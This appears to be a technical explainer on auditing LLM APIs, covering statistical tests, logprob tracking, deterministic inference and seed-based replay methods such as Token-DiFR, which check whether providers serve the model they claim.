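API users could once measure the probabilities of unlisted tokens with logit bias, provided that the returned logprobs included the bias. A bias of b multiplies a token's probability relative to every other token by e^b. Suppose token A is listed with probability 0.5 before any bias is applied, and a bias of 15 makes an unlisted token Z appear in the list with one fifth of A's probability. Z's original probability was then 0.5 × 0.2 × e^(−15), or about 3 × 10^(−8).

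If the list has 20 places and A takes one, each request could reveal 19 other tokens. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 5,300 requests for a single prefix. Those requests would give the full next-token distribution, and so the exact divergence at that step.

Anyone who knows the matrix in a language model's last layer can also calculate all the token logprobs from a few thousand of them. The last layer multiplies a few thousand internal numbers by this fixed matrix to produce scores for the whole vocabulary. Two papers from 2024, cited by Chauvin and colleagues, used API logprobs to work out how many internal numbers a model has and to recover this layer.

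Few leading models still offer the logprobs and logit bias that this method needs. Google no longer returns logprobs for its 3.X models, and OpenAI doesn't return them when a model reasons. OpenAI still lists both features in its API reference, but doesn't specify whether the returned logprobs include the bias. An evaluator can check by adding a bias to one token in the returned list and seeing whether its logprob changes.

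### Detecting a change from logprobs

Many users only want to know whether the model behind an endpoint is still the one they tested. Comparing logprobs for equality doesn't work, because they fluctuate slightly between identical requests, depending on the server's load and hardware. The method of Chauvin and colleagues, logprob tracking, averages out this noise:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs of the top tokens. Repeat this ten times.
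2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest logprob in that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Shuffle the 20 responses between the two periods many times. If the shuffled data rarely give a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

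Logprobs are much more informative than sampled tokens. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.505 between two versions of a model. An evaluator who counts sampled tokens needs about 180,000 samples from each version to detect the change at three standard errors. The token's logprob rises by about 0.01, so if serving noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 18 requests to each version are enough to reach the same threshold.

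To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. The alterations are ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights (LoRA), deleting weights and adding random noise to them, each at a range of strengths. The researchers applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, here the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger difference than a comparison of the original with itself:

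| Method | AUROC | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 220,000 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 49,000 | $146 |

Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the deletion of 0.1 percent of the weights. The algebra test reached an AUROC of 0.9 only when about 6 percent of the weights were missing, and the comparison of answers only when half were. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step did.

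The roughly thousandfold saving is relative to comparing answers. The accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. The yearly cost assumes one request per hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. A complete new sample every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. This monitoring was far less sensitive than the benchmark because, to avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the average logprob difference exceeded 1 nat and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They don't know what the changes were. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two didn't reply. In one case, the tokens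 changed but their probabilities did not, probably because only the tokenizer was different.

### Detecting a change from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a method for endpoints that return only text. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

At a low temperature, the choice between tied tokens is very sensitive to small changes in their scores. If the scores of two tokens differ by g, the sampler picks the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where T is the temperature. When g increases from 0 to 0.02, this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.505 at temperature 1, but from 0.5 to 0.88 at temperature 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to sampling noise goes to infinity for almost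 any small change in the weights if the top tokens are tied, but goes to zero if there is a single top token.

To find border inputs, the evaluator sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one distinct token. Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and serving noise make border inputs common enough for this search to work. The evaluator then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. In each later test, the evaluator samples them three times and compares the token shares with the reference using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

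Using several prompts matters because three samples per prompt are few. When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model returns the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. If the samples are independent, this happens on all five prompts in about one test in 1,000, which would still cause about nine false alarms a year with hourly tests.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year, close to the $1.40 a year for hourly logprob tracking. Its AUROC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

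Border inputs were found on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days detected eight lasting changes. In one of these, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, as its public changelog confirmed.

The method is poorly suited to many of the newest models. It requires a low temperature, which Anthropic rejects for recent Claude models and OpenAI doesn't allow when a model reasons. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting, according to a blog post by Schmalbach that cites Google's migration guide. The method also requires the first token the model generates, which some APIs hide because it is part of the model's reasoning. Two of the 131 endpoints failed for this reason.

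### Why the size of a change is harder to measure

A reliable difference on one prompt proves that a model has changed, but the divergence depends on every token and every prompt, including rare ones. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that logprob tracking could be extended to measure the size of a change, but the method's statistic gives every listed token the same weight, however unlikely. If 18 of 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.1 percent and each becomes twice as likely, the average logprob difference is 0.62 nats, but the divergence is only 0.0004 nats.

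Border inputs exaggerate small changes even more. The score change of 0.02 above has an obvious effect at temperature 0.01, but at temperature 1 the divergence for that token is only 0.00005 nats. The test prompts can also miss a large change. If a provider sends only medical questions to a cheaper model, the prompt "x" will give the same result as before.

A change can be detected only if it stands out from serving noise. Averaging over 100 times as many requests makes random noise ten times smaller, but it doesn't remove a lasting shift, such as one caused by new hardware. Both methods react to such a shift as they would to new weights. A user may want to detect it, since the outputs have changed, but it isn't evidence that anyone altered the model.

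The same noise limits how small a divergence an outside evaluator can reliably attribute to the model. The engines that Yu and colleagues compared diverge by about 1.6 nats over 2,000 tokens even with identical weights, so an evaluator who measures a divergence of that size can't tell whether it comes from the model or the machines running it.

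## Can statistical tests show that outputs came from the claimed model?

Many companies sell access to the same public-weight models, and the versions they serve can behave differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an evaluation of vendors serving Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Some vendors were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference implementation, as measured by coarse statistics on how the model called external tools. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) confirms that performance is inconsistent across vendors. In a later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot attributes many of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding parameters, such as temperature and top-p, but also reports a widespread gap between third-party services and its own.

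A vendor can serve the wrong distribution even with the right weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the genuine K2 weights on the vLLM serving engine, and only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The main fault was a prompt without the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.

Developers make such mistakes with their own models too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 responses from August 5 to September 4, and that another affected two models from August 26 to September 5. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), there were three bugs in all, and a routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. One bug produced stray Thai and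 Chinese characters and a separate one stopped the most likely tokens from being sampled, though Karvonen and colleagues describe them as a single bug. If a sampler drops the most likely of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence at that step is log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the model could have produced either of the remaining tokens anyway.

Some faults lie outside the model service. In 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that changes to the product caused the problems, and that the API and the weights were unaffected. A test of the API would therefore not have detected them. Anthropic also says its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

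Here, P is the claimed model with its intended prompt format and settings, and Q is what the endpoint returns. A test flags an endpoint if its outputs would be surprising under P. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an endpoint that serves P, and its power is how often it flags one that doesn't, whether because of dishonesty or a fault.

### Comparing two sets of completions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples from the endpoint with samples from a trusted copy. For two completions of the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Let A_PP be the average count for two completions from the trusted copy, A_QQ the average for two from the endpoint, and A_PQ the average for one of each. The test statistic is

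A_PP + A_QQ − 2A_PQ.

If the distributions are the same, completions agree as often between the samples as within them, and the statistic is near zero. To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues repeatedly draw both samples from the trusted copy and see how large the statistic gets by chance. Their method is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which compares two distributions using any chosen measure of similarity.

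For the three-output example, where Q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and P is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the expected statistic is 0.38 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.18, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. For longer texts, this sum is added up over positions, so the test compares how often each token appears at each position but ignores how tokens depend on one another. If P writes AA or BB with equal probability and Q chooses each letter independently with equal probability, the statistic is zero on average, although KL(Q||P) is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate all distributions. An exact-match measure could, but a small sample may contain no identical completions.

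The experiments covered five models and used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, with completions of 50 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations to the models were a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) and quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits). With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, the test's median power was 77.4 percent, but its power was much lower for the mildest quantization, to 16 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were not.

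In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, at less than $1 each. It flagged 11 as differing from the published model. Some of these had outputs further from the published model's than those of a different model would have been.

### Ranking each response

The prompts in that test are unusual and repeated, so a provider could recognise them and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one response per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary user requests. The auditor must have the model's weights. The test works as follows:

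1. Send a prompt to the endpoint once, and draw many responses to it from the local copy, typically 100.
2. Score every response by its average log-rank. A token's rank is 1 if the local model considers it the likeliest next token, 2 if it is the second likeliest, and so on.
3. Find the share of local responses with a lower score than the endpoint's response, breaking ties at random. If 73 of 100 score lower, the percentile is 0.73.
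4. Repeat for many prompts and check whether the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the endpoint serves the same distribution.

For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n percentiles as r_1 ≤ … ≤ r_n and measures their distance from evenly spaced values:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i )².

They chose log-rank because it separated a model from its 4-bit version better than four other scores, including log probability. With the same number of API calls, their test had higher power than MMD in every setting they tried, including quantization, fine-tuning and hidden system prompts.

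Because the test pools one percentile from each prompt, opposite differences can cancel. Suppose the endpoint's responses are spread evenly over the lower half of the percentiles for coding prompts and over the upper half for all others. If half the prompts are about coding, the pooled percentiles are even, although the divergence is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, on every prompt. Testing each kind of prompt separately would reveal the difference.

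### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests compare the endpoint with one reference configuration, but honest providers choose different temperatures, truncation thresholds, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether the responses fit any of a range of legitimate configurations. It assumes that these choices shift all responses together, whereas sending some requests to a cheaper model adds a few responses that stand out individually.

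The method scores each response under the claimed model. A token's surprisal is minus its logprob, and its expected value is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The score z is the response's total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation of the total. For example, a response with 135 nats of surprisal has z = 3.5 if the expected total is 100 nats and the standard deviation is 10. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, which removes the shift common to all responses, and counts the responses whose z is still above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on locally generated responses under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, computes the 95th percentile of the count for each configuration, and takes the highest.

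On 26 real endpoints classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. Including penalties among the configurations was essential, because without them the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint. Here are some of the detection rates when a substitute answered 10 percent of 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Response length | Substitute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
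| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 30 tokens | Previous version, third-party host | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 400 tokens | Previous version, third-party host | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 400 tokens | Previous version, developer's host | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 400 tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% |

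The median over all 16 combinations was 99 percent. The third row is a clear failure, and doubling the number of requests didn't help.

Adapted versions of the two earlier tests had no power to detect 10 percent substitution on the short responses when their thresholds also had to allow for every legitimate configuration. This is partly because both statistics are based on squared differences, so replacing a tenth of the responses produces only a hundredth of the signal of replacing all of them. With a count of unusual responses, the signal falls only to about a tenth.

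Other tests use prompts chosen to tell models apart. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts that a model reliably answers the same way, even if wrongly. It caught all 155 substitutions tried, with no false alarms in 16 controls. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which uses prompts for random numbers or strings and each model's biases in answering them to identify the substitute and estimate its share of the traffic.

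### How many outputs an ideal test needs

If an auditor knows both P and Q exactly, the most powerful test adds up the log density ratios of the outputs and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. At a fixed power, its false-alarm rate falls roughly as e^(−n·KL(Q||P)) for n outputs, so reaching a 1 percent rate takes about log(100)/KL(Q||P) outputs.

Best-of-2 selection adds at most 0.19 nats of divergence, so detecting it should take about 24 outputs. When scores have no ties, an exact calculation shows that a test on 24 outputs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate detects the selection 81 percent of the time. Detecting it 99 percent of the time takes 46 outputs. Almost nothing can be learned from a single output. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) restates the Pearson–Neyman lemma, which implies that a test's false-alarm and miss rates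 add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two output distributions. For best-of-2 that distance is at most 1/4, so the two error rates add up to at least 75 percent.

These figures assume that the auditor knows which score the provider used to choose between the drafts. Practical tests are run without that knowledge, so they need more outputs and may miss the selection entirely. API-TAIL is especially unsuited to detecting it, because selecting the better of two drafts can at most double the share of responses with z above 3. If honest scores are normally distributed, the expected number of such responses among 200 rises from 0.27 to at most 0.54.

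Rare selection is also much harder to detect than rare substitution. If a provider uses best-of-2 on one request in ten, the divergence drops to 0.0017 nats, and the ideal test needs about 2,800 outputs. If the provider instead substitutes another model on one request in ten, and that model's responses are individually recognisable, 22 outputs will include at least one of them 90 percent of the time. This fits the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which the number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the substitute's share of the traffic.

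A test can also be too sensitive. The two honest serving engines that Yu and colleagues compared diverge by about 1.6 nats over 2,000 tokens, so an ideal test of exact equality could flag one of them after about three long outputs. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

### Arbitrary differences

An auditor who doesn't know Q has to choose what kind of difference to look for, and the provider can deviate in a way the auditor isn't testing for. For example, the provider could use a secret hash function to turn each text into a random-looking number, and redraw until the number is even. About half of all texts pass, so the divergence is about 0.69 nats. Someone who knows the function can detect this from seven outputs with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, but to anyone else each text looks like an ordinary draw.

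The remaining clue is that texts repeat about twice as often, because there are half as many. With S equally likely texts, a sample of n contains about n²/(2S) identical pairs, so repeats start to appear only when n approaches √S. This is the intuition behind a general result. According to Canonne and colleagues, testing whether an unknown distribution over S outcomes equals a known one or is at least ε away in total variation distance requires on the order of √S/ε² samples in the worst case. If the reference is also available only through samples, this rises to the order of S^(2/3) for a fixed ε. Telling "close enough" from "too far" is harder still, requiring on the order of S/log S samples when the reference is uniform.

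These sample sizes are impractical for text. Gao and colleagues note that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often generate 250 tokens at a time. That allows about 10^1277 possible texts, so √S is more than 10^638. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, √S would be about 4 × 10^37. The tests above can work with a few hundred outputs because quantization, fine-tuning and substitution change simple features of the text. They do not protect against a provider who deliberately hides a difference.

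### Help from an untrusted prover

The provider knows far more about its distribution than the auditor does, and could help with the test even if the auditor doesn't trust it. In 2018, Chiesa and Gur began the study of proofs in which a verifier with a few samples from a distribution exchanges messages with a prover who knows the whole distribution but may lie. An honest prover should convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should convince it of a false one, except with small probability.

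A prover can substantially reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 result by Herman and Rothblum on estimating a distribution's entropy, support size or distance from uniform. Up to logarithmic factors, a verifier needs on the order of S samples alone, but about √S with a prover. Herman and Rothblum's protocol takes two messages and requires the verifier to keep some of its random choices secret. The best known protocol without secret choices needs about S^(2/3) samples.

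However, Chiesa and Gur also proved that even with a prover, verifying that a distribution is uniform takes on the order of √S samples. If the distribution is uniform, the verifier already knows everything an honest prover knows and can compute the prover's replies itself. A protocol that needed fewer samples would therefore give a test that needed fewer samples without any prover, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to a provider who claims to serve a known model, because an auditor with the weights could work out an honest provider's answers about P without the provider's help.

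Canonne and colleagues showed that a verifier can check the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from a reference, with a constant number of samples however large S is. In each round, the verifier secretly flips a coin to choose Q or P, draws an output from that distribution, and asks the prover which one it came from. The best possible prover is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the total variation distance between Q and P, so it can only guess if the two are identical.

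In the hash example, the distance is 1/2, so an insider who knows the function can answer correctly 75 percent of the time. If the verifier requires at least 34 correct answers in 50 rounds, the insider succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a guesser less than 1 percent. The insider could therefore prove that a provider's outputs are far from the claimed distribution without the enormous samples an outsider would need.

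The game can't prove that Q is close to P, because a prover who can tell them apart can pretend otherwise by guessing. Like the lower bounds from classifiers, it therefore can't put an upper limit on divergence. Canonne and colleagues suggest that cryptographic commitments might further reduce the number of samples, but leave this for future work.

### One particular output

A test that detects no difference provides little evidence about any single response. If a provider substitutes another model for one request in a thousand, there is an 82 percent chance that none of an auditor's 200 test requests will go to the substitute. The provider may also treat some users or topics differently, in which case the result applies only to the traffic that the auditor sampled.

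A low probability does not show that a text is suspicious. At an average surprisal of 1 nat per token, any 2,000-token text has a probability of about e^(−2000), even if it came from the claimed model. A surprisal well above its expected value under the model is better evidence. But under the normal approximation, about one genuine response in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above that value, and a dishonest provider can choose a text with ordinary surprisal.

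A provider could sample 1,000 responses from the claimed model and return only the one it prefers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many different outputs are consistent with a distribution, which leaves room for manipulation. Ruling out such selection requires evidence about how the response was sampled, such as the seed.

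## Can an output be checked by running the model again?

A verifier who has the weights, prompt, settings and seed could run the model again and compare the texts. Unlike the statistical tests in the previous section, this would check a single output. But two runs with the same inputs often produce different texts, even when both are done honestly.

### Why identical requests give different outputs

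Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that varying outputs are not usually caused by the GPU adding results in whatever order they finish, although that is a common explanation.

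The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, changes between runs. Kernels, the GPU programs that carry out each operation, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so several cores share a sum and combine their partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user cannot see or control.

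The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are almost tied, but one changed token affects everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then in varying batches. The outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most then differed again almost immediately.

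*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can also significantly change a model's responses.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms of each sum in the same order at every batch size. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest case because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, and use a different number of parts when the server is busier. The invariant kernel always splits them into three parts of 256 and a last part of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

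Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, says this remedy reduces throughput by about 20 percent, but in the original post that figure is for matrix multiplication alone. The whole system took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests without the remedy, 55 seconds with it, and 42 seconds with it and a better attention kernel. The 42-second version still has 38 percent lower throughput. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to software it had not yet optimised.

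The serving engine SGLang builds on the same work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond and colleagues found that its deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24 to 36 percent. The mode slows every request in the batch. When one request out of 11 needed a reproducible answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

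DeepSeek (2026) wrote faster batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models. For attention, one kernel processes each text on a single processing unit of the GPU. When too few texts remain to fill all the units, a second kernel splits each text across several units but adds numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek says the overhead is negligible but gives no measurement.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, outputs can differ when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs and adds up their partial results, so the number of GPUs affects the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, fix the order with a binary tree. Eight partial sums, for example, are always added in pairs to give four sums, which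 are added in pairs to give two, which are then added together. Two GPUs can take half the tree each, and four can take a pair each, without changing any addition. They tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. On average, a prompt produced 12 different outputs with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and one with the tree.

Gond and colleagues keep the fast kernels and correct their occasional errors. Their system, LLM-42, works like this with a window of four tokens:

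1. Start from a token already known to be reproducible, and generate three more in the ordinary way.
2. Run the model over all four tokens in a separate pass that always has the same size, and so always adds in the same order. This pass gives its own choice for the three new tokens and for the one after them.
3. If the three choices match, accept them together with the extra token.
4. Otherwise, keep the tokens before the first mismatch, use the second pass's choice at that position, discard the rest and continue from there.

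LLM-42 also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, so rounding differences can't affect later tokens. Only requests that need reproducible answers go through this check. In the test with 11 requests, the system produced a total of 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a reproducible answer, it regenerated at most 11 percent of tokens.

| Method | Changes it tolerates | Reported cost |
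|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, original | Batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Batch size | 24–36% lower throughput |
| Tree kernels | Batch size and number of GPUs | 22–63% longer response time |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Batch size | "Negligible" for attention |
| LLM-42 | Batch size | Up to 11% of tokens regenerated |

### Recording the conditions instead

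Cankaya showed in June 2026 that ordinary inference is already reproducible to the last bit if the provider records five things: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size of every pass. The first four rarely change while a server is running, and the batch size is one number per pass. If a pass mixes reading prompts with generating text, the provider also has to record the lengths of the texts in it. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so the provider doesn't have to reveal them.

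The exceptions were a few kernels for models with integer-quantized weights, because they do add numbers in order of arrival. These kernels made it impossible to reproduce Kimi-K2-Thinking's outputs exactly. For Qwen3-8B, switching to another kernel solved the problem.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type.

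Imitating a GPU this way is slow, so Cankaya proposes random spot checks. If a share p of the provider's records is false, k independent checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 percent and k = 3,200, that is 96 percent. But the 3,200 checked texts come from only 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsifies whole batches, there are only 50 independent checks, and the probability drops to 5 percent.

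Rounding errors can also be evidence. If a provider secretly adds its own work to a batch, the larger batch usually changes the last digits of the other results. Batch-invariant kernels would remove that evidence. Cankaya therefore suggests that providers might be required to use kernels whose results depend on whatever a regulator wants to check.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service based on exact replay. Each request fixes the GPU type, software versions, sampling settings and seed. The operator publishes an encrypted record of the request and answer, and for a limited time anyone can demand a replay. If someone does, the operator loses a deposit unless at least two thirds of a committee of verifiers get exactly the same bytes.

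### Checking sampled tokens with the same seed

A verifier who has different hardware, or no record of the batch sizes, needs a test that tolerates rounding errors. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR for this purpose. It relies on how vLLM and most other modern serving engines draw tokens, a method called Gumbel-max sampling. For each token i, the sampler uses the seed to draw a number u_i between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise:

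g_i = −log(−log u_i).

It then picks the token with the largest ℓ_i + T·g_i, where ℓ_i is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature.

This gives each token exactly its softmax probability. When T = 1, the token with the largest ℓ_i + g_i is the one with the smallest (−log u_i)/e^(ℓ_i). This value behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate e^(ℓ_i). Among several such events, the probability that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

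Here is the calculation for one token, using log probabilities as the scores and a temperature of 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score | −0.693 | −1.204 | −1.609 |
| u, from the seed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Noise | −0.186 | 1.031 | 0.225 |
| Score plus noise | −0.879 | −0.173 | −1.384 |
| Margin if the provider returns this token | 0.706 | 0 | 1.211 |

An honest provider returns B. The last row shows the margin by which each token falls short of the winner. If the provider returns A, the margin is 0.706, which is too large to be an ordinary rounding error. Without the seed, A would look unremarkable because it is the most likely token.

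If the seed had given A u = 0.55 instead, A's total would be −0.179, only 0.006 below B's. An honest provider with slightly different rounding might then return A.

To check a whole text, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Run the model once over the prompt and the provider's text, which gives the scores at every position. This has about three to five times the throughput of generating the text.
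2. Recreate the noise from the seed and find the winning token at each position.
3. Subtract the returned token's total from the winner's. If truncation should have excluded the returned token, the margin is infinite.
4. Cap very large margins, average over many tokens and compare the result with averages from honest runs.

Because the verifier always uses the provider's own text as the prefix, one mismatch doesn't cause others later on.

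### How well Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and report that over 98 percent of tokens match, though the rate depends on the model and equipment. It was about 99 percent for the two smaller models. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 97 percent when the provider and verifier used different types of GPU, and 95 percent when the provider used a different serving engine.

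The match rate alone is a weak test, because many tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the noise. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent of tokens matched. The margins are more informative. The next table gives the AUROC for telling altered systems from honest ones by their average margin on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest runs used two types of GPU.

| Tokens | Wrong seed | Weights in 4 bits | Attention cache in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
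|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens but missed a small temperature change. It also missed a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large margins made this bug detectable within 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, the ordinary average of the margins was enough to detect every alteration within a few thousand tokens.

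Changing the serving engine caused a bigger problem. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on Hugging Face's software had an average margin of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the 4-bit model on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main honest set and concluded that users must decide which differences are acceptable.

The seed also makes cheating harder. A provider can fool a test based on average surprisal by serving a 4-bit model and lowering the temperature until the average looks right. This trick reduced such a test to near chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

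At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way. Two were close to their advertised configurations. The other three differed more, and two of those used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. But a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. Testing ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept or disclose seeds, and the verifier must have the weights.

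### What the tolerance allows

Averaging over thousands of tokens verifies a provider's traffic as a whole, but it is much harder to prove that a single token was altered. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.2, and one in 10,000 above about 2, so a margin of 0.706, as in the example, could easily occur in an honest text of 2,000 tokens.

Near ties also give the provider some freedom, which exact replay removes. Suppose a 2,000-token text has 40 positions where the verifier would accept either of two tokens. The provider can then choose among about 2^40 texts. Whichever token it picks at a near tie, the result is still roughly an ordinary draw from the model, because the noise was almost equally likely to favour either one. By the log N argument, these choices allow a divergence of up to about 40 log 2, or 27.7 nats. A provider could also use them to hide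 a message in the text.

### Activation fingerprints

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, show a change in the weights much sooner than tokens do, because they differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same. In TOPLOC, a 2025 method that Karvonen and colleagues use for comparison, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. The verifier then runs the model over the text and checks whether it gets similar values.

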